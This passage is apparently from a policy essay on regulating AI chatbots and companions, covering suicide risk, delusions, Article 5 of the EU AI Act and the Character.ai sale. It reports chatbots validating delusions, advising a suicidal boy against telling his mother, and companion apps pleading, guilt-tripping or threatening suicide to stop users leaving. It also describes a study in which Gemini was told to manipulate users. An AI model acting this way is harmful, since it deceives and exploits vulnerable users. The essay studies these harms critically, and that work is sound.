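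A dangerous chatbot could also produce the number of cases we know about. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1%, it would cause about 800 extra deaths a year. A researcher would miss this increase if they estimated the users' normal rate at 10 per 100,000 when it was really 9.9. If ChatGPT instead lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent about 800 deaths a year, but prevented deaths don't lead to lawsuits. The number of known cases also depends on whether relatives can unlock the person's phone, lawyers take the case and journalists report it.

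A large provider could find out much more by staggering a release at random. Suppose OpenAI gave a safer model to a randomly chosen half of its users one month before the rest. On the assumptions above, about 3,300 people in each half would die by suicide during that month, and a difference of about 5% between the halves would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. The hard part would be linking users to death records in many countries without exposing their conversations.

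### What a transcript can show

Clinicians can judge a chatbot's replies without knowing what happened to the user, just as they can fault a therapist who tells a suicidal patient to hide his thoughts from his family, even if the patient survives. In 2025, OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health conversations. In difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, these experts found 52% fewer undesired answers from its new model, GPT-5, than from the older GPT-4o. The comparison is not evidence that GPT-4o's answers killed anyone, but it shows that OpenAI could improve them.

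In OpenAI's automated tests, the updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these cases because they were likely to produce failures, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI wrote the standards and published the results itself, which is a reason for some caution. By April 2026, it had released a newer model, GPT-5.5, according to Florida's complaint.

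Experts sometimes disagree about what makes a good reply. OpenAI's clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time. It is hard to decide whether a chatbot should end a conversation with someone in crisis, because ending it might leave a frightened person alone and continuing might deepen their reliance on the chatbot. The Center for Humane Technology criticises ChatGPT because it "did not disengage" from Adam Raine. But in OpenAI's model reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, ChatGPT denies the belief, suggests a crisis line and then invites him to keep talking.

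Transcripts can also help establish what caused a particular death. If a boy writes that he is about to tell his mother, the chatbot advises against it and he then drops the idea, the order of events supports the claim that the advice changed what he did. A jury would still have to weigh the possibility that he might have changed his mind anyway. A legislator does not need to settle that question to justify a rule against such advice, just as a regulator can recall cars with faulty brakes without proving that the brakes caused a particular crash.

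### Delusions involving chatbots

Sycophancy could plausibly make a delusion worse. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him. A friend might express doubt, but a sycophantic chatbot agrees and asks what else he has noticed. If it remembers past conversations, it may mention the spying next week as though it were fact.

According to the Daily Journal, plaintiffs in a wrongful-death case against OpenAI claim that ChatGPT's sycophancy, together with its memory, deepened the psychosis of a user named Soelberg. They also argue that a chatbot that validates paranoid delusions puts the user's relatives at risk of violence. If they are right, the harm principle could justify a restriction even for competent adults, because the victims include people who never chose to use the system. The judge has refused to halt the case in favour of a related one in state court, but that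 procedural decision does not confirm the allegations.

Clinical evidence is starting to appear. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of electronic health records at a large medical centre. The researchers found an association between chatbot use and worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients. Of the cases they classed as "AI psychosis", 61% involved people in their first episode of psychosis.

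Health records are better evidence than news stories because clinicians have examined the patients, but they leave it uncertain whether the chatbot use or the illness came first. A person who is becoming psychotic may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and spend the night talking to a chatbot, so heavy use may be an early symptom. Delusions also tend to incorporate whatever technology is at hand, so a delusion about a chatbot doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. But clinicians who never ask about chatbots will miss cases. The 61% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the centre's patients with psychosis were in their first episode.

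If first-episode patients are the most vulnerable, a law barring people with psychosis from chatbots would miss many of those it was meant to protect, because they have no earlier diagnosis and may not think they are ill. A rule against affirming delusions would cover them without anyone having to identify them, and would barely restrict other users. It would need an exception for fiction, since a novelist may want a chatbot to affirm a paranoid character's delusions.

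### Acting before there is proof

Legislators have acted before the evidence is settled. In September 2026, for example, California's governor signed new laws to protect children from chatbots and social media, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* (2026). The precautionary argument for acting early is that deaths are irreversible, good studies may take years, and vulnerable people will keep using chatbots in the meantime. This argument applies even if the average user is not harmed, since a chatbot could comfort most people slightly and still drive a few to suicide.

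The argument is strong when users lose little from a restriction. A rule that chatbots must not help a suicidal person plan his death takes almost nothing of value from anyone, so even a modest chance of saving lives justifies it. The argument is much weaker when the restriction could itself lead to deaths, because caution is then also a reason not to restrict. Some people in crisis may have nobody else to talk to in the middle of the night. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can offer "a supportive space" where people process their feelings, and can guide them towards friends, family or professionals, but the company has an obvious interest in saying so and offers no estimate of lives saved. The experiments in which companions briefly relieved loneliness make some benefit plausible, although lonely volunteers differ from people planning suicide.

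Whether a law making chatbots refuse to discuss suicide would save lives depends on how many deaths their replies cause and how many they prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that among the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, bad replies cause 30 deaths and good replies prevent 60. Refusal would then prevent 30 deaths but cause 60, while a law that corrected the bad replies and kept the good ones would prevent 30 and cause none. If bad replies instead caused 60 deaths and good ones prevented 30, refusal would save 30 lives on balance, but correction would save 60.

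Nobody knows the real numbers, but in both cases correction does better than refusal if it works. The case for refusal therefore depends on evidence that providers cannot correct the replies reliably. OpenAI reports over 95% reliability in a test of long, difficult conversations, which still allows many failures among 1.2 million people a week. Safeguards outside the conversation can also fail. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers one reported failure. Independent testing would help a legislator judge whether correction is enough.

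Florida's requested injunction would go well beyond correcting replies by keeping minors off ChatGPT and blocking new models. Keeping minors off would remove any support ChatGPT gives them along with the harm. Blocking new models could prolong the use of worse ones if each new model handles crises better than the last, as GPT-5 did in OpenAI's comparison with GPT-4o.

Uthmeier's complaint that nobody alerted the authorities about Enneking suggests a narrower duty, but that duty has drawbacks too. On the earlier assumptions, about 1,540 ChatGPT users die by suicide each week. Even if OpenAI's system flagged all of them beforehand, they would be only about one in 780 of the 1.2 million people flagged. If OpenAI called the police about everyone flagged, officers would be sent to hundreds of people who were not about to die for each person who was, and some users would stop confiding in the chatbot.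 A trained reviewer who alerted the authorities only about specific and imminent plans, as Uthmeier says Enneking's were, would disturb far fewer people but miss some who had kept their plans vague.

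## When is influence manipulation, and is it wrong even if it does no harm?

Some philosophers think manipulation wrongs people even when it leaves them no worse off. If they are right, a legislator could restrict manipulative companion systems without waiting for better evidence about loneliness, dependence or suicide. She would still have to know which kinds of influence count as manipulation, and philosophers disagree about that.

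### Saying goodbye to a companion

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users explicitly said goodbye to the chatbot before leaving in about 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of records, and in more than half of some very long conversations. Software can easily recognise these goodbyes, so a provider can respond just as the user is about to go.

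The researchers sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular companion apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated the users, making small talk for four exchanges before the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two of the researchers read the replies and classed 37% of those from PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai and Chai as manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The researchers expected no manipulative replies from the sixth app, Flourish, a mental health app in which De Freitas owns shares, and found none. The most common type of manipulative reply suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" Others claimed that the chatbot would suffer, or hinted at something interesting to come.

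The audit shows what the apps write to a new user, but someone who has chatted with a companion for a year might get different replies. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random, so some possessive replies may have come from fictional characters whose fans like them to be possessive.

De Freitas and his co-authors had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then gave each person one of six replies at random. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" they stayed for 43 seconds and sent 0.98 messages. The most effective reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", after which they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The researchers describe this as a boost of up to 14 times,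 a multiple that is so large because people wrote almost nothing after the neutral farewell. The reply delayed them by less than a minute and a half.

Curiosity explained much of the response to the promise of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and neither did guilt, perhaps because few people feel guilty towards a chatbot they met fifteen minutes earlier. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. However, everyone had said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may not have wanted to leave.

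### What makes influence manipulative?

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers honest reasons, and from coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative. But some influence fits none of these three categories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of a man who dresses up for a job interview. He offers no argument and makes no threat, yet it would be odd to say that he manipulates anyone. The entry reviews several proposed definitions of manipulation.

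*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as deliberately exploiting weaknesses in someone's decision-making in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. For example, someone who wants a clean house might falsely tell their partner that the partner's mother is coming to visit. The definition explains why people feel played when they find out they have been manipulated.

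The view that manipulation must be hidden has trouble explaining guilt trips and nagging, which are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one, and they hold that manipulation succeeds only while its target is unaware of it. But a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the nagging may still work. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. Buyers may know what the agent is doing and still want the house. Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, exposing it is enough to end it, which puts the burden on victims to get better at spotting tricks.

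On this account, whether the reply "You're leaving already?" is manipulative depends on what must be hidden from the user. She can see that the reply invites her to stay, but she probably can't see whether the provider kept such replies because they lengthen conversations. If hiding that motive is what makes the reply manipulative, a notice disclosing it would make the same reply honest influence. Yet the reply still seems manipulative if she reads the notice and stays anyway because leaving feels rude.

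On one account, influence is manipulation when it bypasses reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal advert that made people buy a drink without noticing the message, if such adverts worked. If manipulation must skip deliberation altogether, hardly any everyday guilt trips qualify. If it only has to work through something other than reasons, the account covers too much, including graphic warnings about smoking.

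*Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) discusses a counterexample from the philosopher Moti Gorin. A politician who doesn't care about the environment wins votes with good arguments for protecting it. Gorin thinks she manipulates the voters, even though she engages their reason. The example is debatable, since her arguments are sound and the voters should worry instead about what she will do in office.

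"You're leaving already?" is probably manipulation on the loose version but not on the strict one, because the user can read it, think about it and leave. Of the people who wrote back to this reply, 55% did so politely, which suggests that they stayed out of politeness. That is a good reason to stay with a human host, whose feelings a guest might hurt, but a poor reason to keep talking to a chatbot if it has no feelings.

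In 1996, Robert Noggle proposed that manipulation is inducing a faulty mental state. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) explains that Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. A belief should be true and relevant, a desire should fit what the person thinks she has reason to do, and an emotion should draw her attention to what matters. On this account, a manipulator deliberately moves a lever away from its ideal setting, as judged by his own ideals, just as a liar says what he himself believes to be false.

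Werner's counterexample to Noggle's account is Egon, who cares only about satisfying his own desires and sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal state when they serve him. Egon deceives people and plays on their emotions, but he never moves them away from what he considers ideal, so on Noggle's account he never manipulates anyone. Emotional blackmail is a different problem for the account, because a woman who threatens to end a friendship gives her friend a real reason to comply, and the friend may have no false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle has since widened his account to cover people who give in against their own better judgement, but it still leaves out a friend who gives in because the threat has made it the sensible thing to do.

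"You're leaving already?" suggests that the user is going too early and that the chatbot minds. If the provider believes neither and wants her to believe both, Noggle's account counts this as manipulation. The attempt is enough, even though guilt kept nobody chatting in the experiment. But someone has to make the attempt, and perhaps nobody at the provider ever thought about this reply.

One account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote about consent in medicine, described a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. Such pressure makes refusal uncomfortable, whereas coercion would make it unreasonable. The account explains nagging and emotional blackmail well, but it doesn't cover Iago, who destroys Othello by deceiving him. Most of its defenders therefore claim only that pressure is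 one form of manipulation.

"You're leaving already?" puts only slight pressure on the user, because leaving is awkward for just a moment. Another reply from the experiment applies much more pressure: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

**Indifference to reasons.** For Klenk, influence is manipulative when someone aims at a result and does not choose the method in order to show the other person good reasons. A manipulator may use the truth, a lie or a sad face, whichever works. The influence can be hidden or open. This definition seems too broad, since people also choose jokes to stop a friend brooding, or a suit for an interview, because they work. Klenk acknowledges the related danger that every generative AI system might count as manipulative, which would make the label useless.

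Klenk suggests testing for manipulation by comparing what the system wrote with what it would have written if the aim had been to show the user her reasons. A companion with that aim might write, "You wanted to finish your application tonight, and it's due at midnight." It would not ask "You're leaving already?", and it would state its "one more thing" instead of hinting at it. On this account, the goodbye replies are manipulative if the apps produce them because the replies hold users' attention.

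The 37% figure therefore depends partly on how manipulation is defined, which is disputed. Someone who thinks a mild "already?" is not manipulation would drop the most common category, and the rate would fall to about 25%, which would still include the pleading and the threats.

Some philosophers have given up looking for a single definition of manipulation. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen argues that cases of manipulation resemble one another to varying degrees and have no sharp boundary. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose book *Manipulation* appeared the same year, also doubts that the everyday concept has a precise definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose. This approach is sensible for legislators, who can forbid a specific practice,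 such as an AI system pleading with a user who has said goodbye, without deciding what it has in common with other kinds of manipulation. But a law that simply banned "manipulation" would leave providers and courts to decide what the word covers.

### Whose intention counts?

Manipulation normally seems to require intention. The philosopher Marcia Baron points out that it would be strange to apologise for manipulating someone without having realised it. But Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan never consciously intends this. Manne thinks Joan is still manipulating them.

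Software makes such cases common. Klenk describes a website owner who lets a program test several designs and automatically keep the one that sells most. The winning design may trick customers even though the owner has never looked at it. A companion system could develop clingy replies in a similar way if its provider trained it on replies that kept conversations going. The farewell audit cannot show whether this happened or whether someone instructed the chatbot to keep users from leaving.

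One could say that manipulation needs no intention, or that a system without intentions can only do something similar to manipulation. On Klenk's account, whether a reply manipulates depends on its function, so a system can manipulate even if nobody planned it. One could also blame the designers for taking too little care to prevent it.

Responsibility for a chatbot's manipulation depends on what the people and companies behind it knew and did. A regulator doesn't have to decide whether the chatbot itself has intentions, because only people and companies can pay fines. A provider that told its chatbot to plead with departing users intended the pleading. One that trained for long conversations and never checked how the system achieved them was careless. If its staff later see the pleading in the records and the extra minutes in the usage figures but leave it in place, they have chosen to keep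 it. Responsibility is harder to assign when a user has created a jealous character and shared it with others, since the provider may have supplied only the tools.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Suppose a chatbot invents a deadline to hurry a man into buying shares in a fund. He may ignore it, buy and lose his savings, or buy and double his money. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) would find process harm in all three cases, because the false deadline interferes with his reasoning. It would find outcome harm only if he loses his savings, since the influence must both succeed and leave him worse off.

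The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. For some participants, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues, such as guilt, fear and false urgency. For others, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. A control group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants gave their views again and decided whether to act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

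The researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, where 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one when it was instructed to manipulate, against 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views or actions on policy. The instructions did make a difference on a few measures in conversations on other topics, such as changing people's minds about supplements. People's beliefs changed less in conversations with appeals to guilt or fear, and more in those that disparaged a group of people. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

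Overall, Akbulut and colleagues found no consistent link between how often the model used manipulative cues and how well it persuaded. A regulator therefore can't use the number of cues to estimate how much damage a system does. Changed minds don't establish manipulation either, since honest facts also change minds. Both measures are also rough, because an appeal to fear may be a fair warning, and a participant who changed his mind about a policy may have been right to do so.

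The experiments cannot show whether process harm is wrong when nobody ends up worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy addresses this question with a thought experiment. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He may have done the right thing, but it would have been better to help her without manipulation. If so, there is a moral objection to manipulation even when it benefits its target. Philosophers call such an act pro tanto wrong, meaning that other considerations can outweigh the objection.

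Philosophers differ on why manipulation is objectionable. Many say that it undermines autonomy, although *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) argues that a person can be fully autonomous while someone manipulates her. Massimo Renzo thinks the manipulator uses the victim's ability to reason and choose for the manipulator's own ends. His account fits the goodbye messages well, because the provider takes a user's politeness, which serves her among friends and colleagues, and uses it to keep her in the app.

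Others doubt that manipulation is wrong in itself. Sarah Buss notes that courtship involves a lot of it, and Cohen thinks it often only eases awkwardness between people. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. On her view, a companion chatbot's "I need you" might wrong users by deceiving them, while "You're leaving already?" would wrong them only if they have a right to leave without argument.

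These doubts are good reasons not to pass a law that treats every manipulative remark as an injury, but they do much less to excuse the invented deadline. The man who ignored it lost nothing, but the provider still tried to get his money by deceiving him, and a regulator need not wait for another customer to fall for it. The case for acting without proof of damage is stronger when a system deceives people than when it only charms them.

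### Friends and advertisers do it too

It is legal for a friend at a party to say "You're leaving already?" and for an advert to associate a perfume with glamour instead of describing its scent. Why should a companion app face stricter rules?

A friend who urges a guest to stay may use the same words as a companion app, but the friend's are usually true. She will miss her guest, and if she overdoes it, she risks the friendship. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and those terms vary. Guests expect a host to protest a little, but a user who opens an app for company has not obviously agreed to let its provider work on her feelings to increase its income. There are good reasons to keep the law out of friendships even when friends behave badly, because enforcing it would mean policing private conversation. Those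 reasons hardly apply to replies that a company's software sends to millions of customers.

Advertising is a closer comparison, since advertisers also influence people for money. Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very rarely manipulates its audience, and Michael Phillips later collected evidence that its critics greatly overestimate its power. But viewers of an advert know that someone is selling them something. A companion AI's reply comes during a conversation the user may treat as friendship, just after she has said what she wants to do.

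The objection is partly right. Charm is much of what people want from a companion system, and a rule against emotional influence would ban the product. Critics also risk calling people manipulated whenever they make choices the critics dislike. Sarah Skwire makes this complaint about economists who see manipulation behind purchases they consider irrational. Some users who stay after "You're leaving already?" may have changed their minds. The experiment gives that reading only limited support, because enjoyment did not explain why people stayed and most of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving.

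### The threshold in Article 5

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation by AI. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the exploitation of weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The practice must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, so a provider can breach the ban without intending to distort anyone's behaviour. But the ban applies only if the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, that harm can be physical, psychological or financial.

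A chatbot that used deception to talk a depressed user out of seeing a doctor could meet the Article 5 test. The chatbot message "You're leaving already?" almost certainly would not, because it delayed people by an average of 27 seconds in the experiment, and process harm alone is not enough, however many users experience it.

There is a good argument for setting the threshold high. A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If any reply that someone might call manipulative could lead to such a fine, providers would have reason to remove harmless warmth along with the pleading. The threshold also keeps ordinary advertising and flirtation outside the ban.

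But small harms add up. Suppose an app receives 10 million goodbyes a day and delays the user by 27 seconds each time. Users would lose 75,000 hours a day in total, although nobody would lose enough to complain about. Article 5 also mentions harm to groups, but it is uncertain whether a court would add up such short delays. Harm is also difficult to prove. A regulator can test an app's replies before release, but serious harm usually appears later and is hard to trace to particular messages. Since manipulative cues did not reliably predict success in the DeepMind experiments, finding many of them in a test would not establish that significant harm was likely.

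Competition may not remove the problem either. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a goodbye and one of the six replies. Pleading and threats of restraint made people more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The promise of "one more thing", which had kept people longest, had neither effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. A provider could therefore drop the pleading and threats, keep the most effective tactic and lose few customers.

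The threshold therefore suits a ban with very large fines, but it is too high to be the only rule. A lighter rule could forbid companion systems from pleading, threatening or withholding information to keep a user who has said goodbye. It would carry modest penalties and require no proof of harm. A user who wanted to stay would lose little, because she could keep typing. The rule would need an exception for adults who knowingly choose a possessive character in a story. "You're leaving already?" would be a borderline case that a regulator could reasonably ignore.

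## Is a provider's power over an attached user a reason to regulate?

Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that a provider's power to change a companion system's personality overnight or shut it down wrongs users even if no update ever hurts them. This objection applies even if the system never lies to its user, never pleads when she says goodbye and leaves her no lonelier.

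Lange argues that providers give companions names, memories and a warm manner so that users will confide in them and come to rely on them. Users then expect a companion, like a friend, to be committed to them, to be safe to confide in and to answer for how it treats them. But the provider alone decides how the companion behaves and whether it continues to exist, and the provider takes no part in the conversation. If the companion turns cold, the user can complain to it, but the companion didn't make the change and cannot undo it. Lange concludes that it is pro tanto wrong to encourage these expectations while keeping the power to defeat them, though the comfort a companion gives might outweigh the wrong.

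### What a companion lacks

Lange sets out three conditions that expectations of friendship or romance depend on. One of these, independence, requires each party's contributions to come from within the relationship rather than from an outsider's specifications. A friend's sympathy is now her own, even though her upbringing shaped her, whereas an AI companion improvises within a tone, a style and limits that its provider has set.

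Non-Control requires that no outsider can decide at will how either party in a relationship behaves towards the other. The hardest comparison is with a nanny, because parents can instruct and dismiss her. They can ask her to be gentler at mealtimes, but if they dislike her temperament they have to hire someone else, whereas a provider can rewrite a companion's temperament.

Non-Substitutability requires that no outsider can replace or remove either party while the relationship formally continues. A patient whose doctor retires begins a new relationship with the next one. But when a provider replaces the model behind a companion, the name and chat history remain, so the user appears to be talking to the same companion.

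Meeting these conditions doesn't make a relationship good, since an abusive marriage can meet all of them. A relationship can also fail them without wronging anyone. Readers' relationships with characters in novels fail them, and nobody thinks a novelist wrongs readers by killing a character. Lange replies that companions invite the user into a long two-way exchange that encourages the expectations of a personal relationship. The objection to the provider's power therefore applies only weakly to a general-purpose chatbot whose provider tolerates its use as a companion, and not at all to a companion that runs on the user's own computer under her control.

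### Replika's change of February 2023

In February 2023, Luka, which makes Replika, removed sexually explicit role-play from the app. Users then described companions they had known for months or years as "cold" and "distant". Lange cites research by De Freitas and colleagues in which users saw the updated companion as a different entity, and a study of Reddit posts in which users called the change a betrayal. People who were upset had more reason to post than people who were relieved, so the posts are poor evidence of how many users grieved or for how long.

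Luka made the change in response to chatbots that had become sexually aggressive, the American law professor Clare Huntington writes in *AI Companions and Family Law*. Luka therefore hurt some users with the same power that allowed it to protect others. Lange objects that users could neither prevent the change nor reverse it from within the conversation. A setting that let each adult refuse or keep explicit role-play might have served both groups, if Luka could have made it reliable.

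### The sale of Character.ai

The company behind Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It planned to sell the platform, including users' chats. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract left out all nine conditions on user data that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set.

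In November, the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had existed for one day. When the judge made the company reveal who was behind the $10 million bid, it named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). The deal depended on a court order transferring the chats without users' further consent (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026).

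Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI user data, saying the company had promised users never to sell it (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). By their count, the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) adds that the data included risk scores for users the company had flagged and conversations with characters posing as therapists and doctors. These descriptions come from the attorneys general rather than a court.

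Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney won a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. The new owner will run the platform, and adults' chats will move with it so they can continue without interruption, but accounts of users under 18 will not. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

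Much of the states' objection does not depend on attachment and would apply equally to a bankrupt clinic selling its patients' files. But a patient can take her file to another doctor and lose little, whereas a companion's chat history is also its memory, so blocking the transfer would erase users' companions as well as keep their secrets from the buyer. A court could instead require the company to ask each adult user whether to transfer, download or delete their chats. Active users would see the question when they logged in, and the company could delete the chats of those who never answered. The buyer would probably pay less for a platform with fewer records, so the company's creditors would recover less.

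### Arguing with a companion

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Ten were still in the relationship. Thirteen of the 16 also took part in a diary study, in which they chose excerpts from their chats to match prompts such as a bedtime conversation.

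Some of the accounts fit Lange's argument closely. One woman objected that her companion turned every topic into sex, and it replied that sexuality was part of its nature. Another told hers to stop making sexual remarks, and it apologised and then started again. A human partner who apologises takes on an obligation to behave better, but the companion's apology created no such obligation because the provider, which could have changed the behaviour, wasn't in the conversation.

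One woman reported that her AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and that she used up her free daily messages trying to win him back and then had to pay for more. Another participant said a companion threatened to kill itself when they tried to break up with it. Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. They also describe jealousy, quarrels and sexual pressure over months, which the experiments on farewell messages did not cover.

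Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to their users, but chats are weak evidence of a company's intent. The message limit may be an ordinary one that arguments use up quickly. Another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book. The researchers recruited people through Reddit, RedNote and Discord and approached some who had posted publicly about their relationships, so the participants may be unusually committed users. Participants also chose which excerpts to share and may have left some out from embarrassment. With 16 people and no comparison group, the study shows that these things happen but not how often. Some participants were content, including a man who said that his companion's apparent understanding of his autism helped his mental health and was well worth the $40 he paid.

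### Companions that never end and companions that suddenly do

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, analyse four traits in detail:

- **No natural endpoint.** A companion doesn't grow old or move to another city, so a user who wants to stop has to do the abandoning. Some Replika users report guilt about deleting theirs.
- **Vulnerability to closure.** The provider may shut the product down or change it beyond recognition. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's main interface, some users mourned the older model.
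- **High attachment anxiety.** A needy or jealous companion may discourage its user from seeing other people.
- **A tendency to arouse protectiveness.** A companion that expresses fear or suffering may lead people to make sacrifices for it, or to resist shutting down a system they believe to be dangerous.

The researchers drew on science fiction as well as real incidents to find the traits. They link each trait to possible causes, such as commercial incentives, and possible harms, such as reduced autonomy, and present these causal links as hypotheses for others to test. A regulator can use their analysis to decide what to measure but could not cite it as proof of harm.

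The lack of an endpoint and the risk of closure need different remedies. A law requiring providers to keep companions running would spare users a sudden loss but could make it harder for them to leave. Knox and colleagues suggest designing gentler endings, like those of some Tamagotchis, 1990s virtual pets that grew up, found a partner and left. Users who hadn't asked for such an ending might experience it as another change imposed by the company, so they should decide when the relationship ends.

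### What family law could teach

Huntington begins with attachment, the human need to form close bonds and depend on them for security. Attachment makes people vulnerable, and an imbalance of power makes it easier to exploit them. Family law already responds to both. It protects children from abusive parents, and at divorce it can award support to a spouse who gave up earnings to care for the family. If the law stayed out of these relationships, it would in effect side with the stronger party. Huntington thinks lawmakers should likewise correct the imbalance between providers and users.

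She takes two aims from family law, which are to encourage relationships that help people and to reduce the harm done by bad ones. She doesn't claim that a companion is like a spouse, or propose that users should be able to sue one for divorce. On her argument, the state has an interest in encouraging companions if they relieve loneliness, and in limiting the harm if they make people lonelier. Since the trials found little average effect either way, this part of her argument supports few restrictions on adults at present.

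The comparison of power is more useful, but it has limits. Family law does not regulate most friendships, and an AI companion may be more like a friend than a spouse. Huntington replies that the law has adapted before, for example when legislators extended domestic violence rules from married couples to people who are dating. But an AI companion cannot injure a user or follow her home, as a violent boyfriend can, and a user who deletes it keeps her house and her income. Its power over her is emotional, which is a reason to regulate how it behaves when she tries to leave but a weaker reason to regulate the whole relationship.

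### Loyalty and liability

A duty of loyalty would forbid a provider from using its power over users to benefit itself at their expense. Huntington cites the legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards, who point out that platforms deal with people constantly, in an environment they build and adjust for each person. Lange compares providers with doctors and lawyers, who owe loyalty to clients who arrive already vulnerable. On this view, a companion's provider has even stronger obligations because it helps create the vulnerability.

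A duty of loyalty gives a clear answer in some cases. A provider that trained a companion to start quarrels to sell messages would plainly breach it. In the Replika case, however, some users wanted explicit role-play and others wanted protection from it, so telling the company to be loyal to all of them would not have settled what it should do. This gives some support to ITIF's complaint about the loosely worded duty in North Carolina's bill. Lange's more specific proposals would be easier to follow, such as notice before a change of personality, independent review of updates that affect established relationships, and limits on making money from intimate disclosures. A provider should also not let a companion promise "I'll always be here for you" unless it is willing to keep that promise.

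Product liability applies after a user has been harmed. The user could argue that the companion was defective or that the provider failed to warn of its dangers. Knox and colleagues explain that American courts have mostly rejected similar claims against makers of video games and fast food, often because the companies could blame the plaintiffs' existing tendencies or say that the risks were obvious. Claims for purely emotional harm are even harder to win. The user must show that the company knowingly disregarded an obvious risk of severe emotional harm and behaved in a way that a civilised community would find intolerable, so someone suing over their grief for a changed Replika would almost certainly lose.

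A user whose provider had promised privacy or permanence might do better under state laws against deceptive practices. But damages are worth little if the provider is bankrupt, and many companions are likely to disappear when their providers go bankrupt. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend that companies publish a closure plan at launch. The plan could include insurance to keep the servers running for a time, or a commitment to release the code.

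### Can't every service change its terms?

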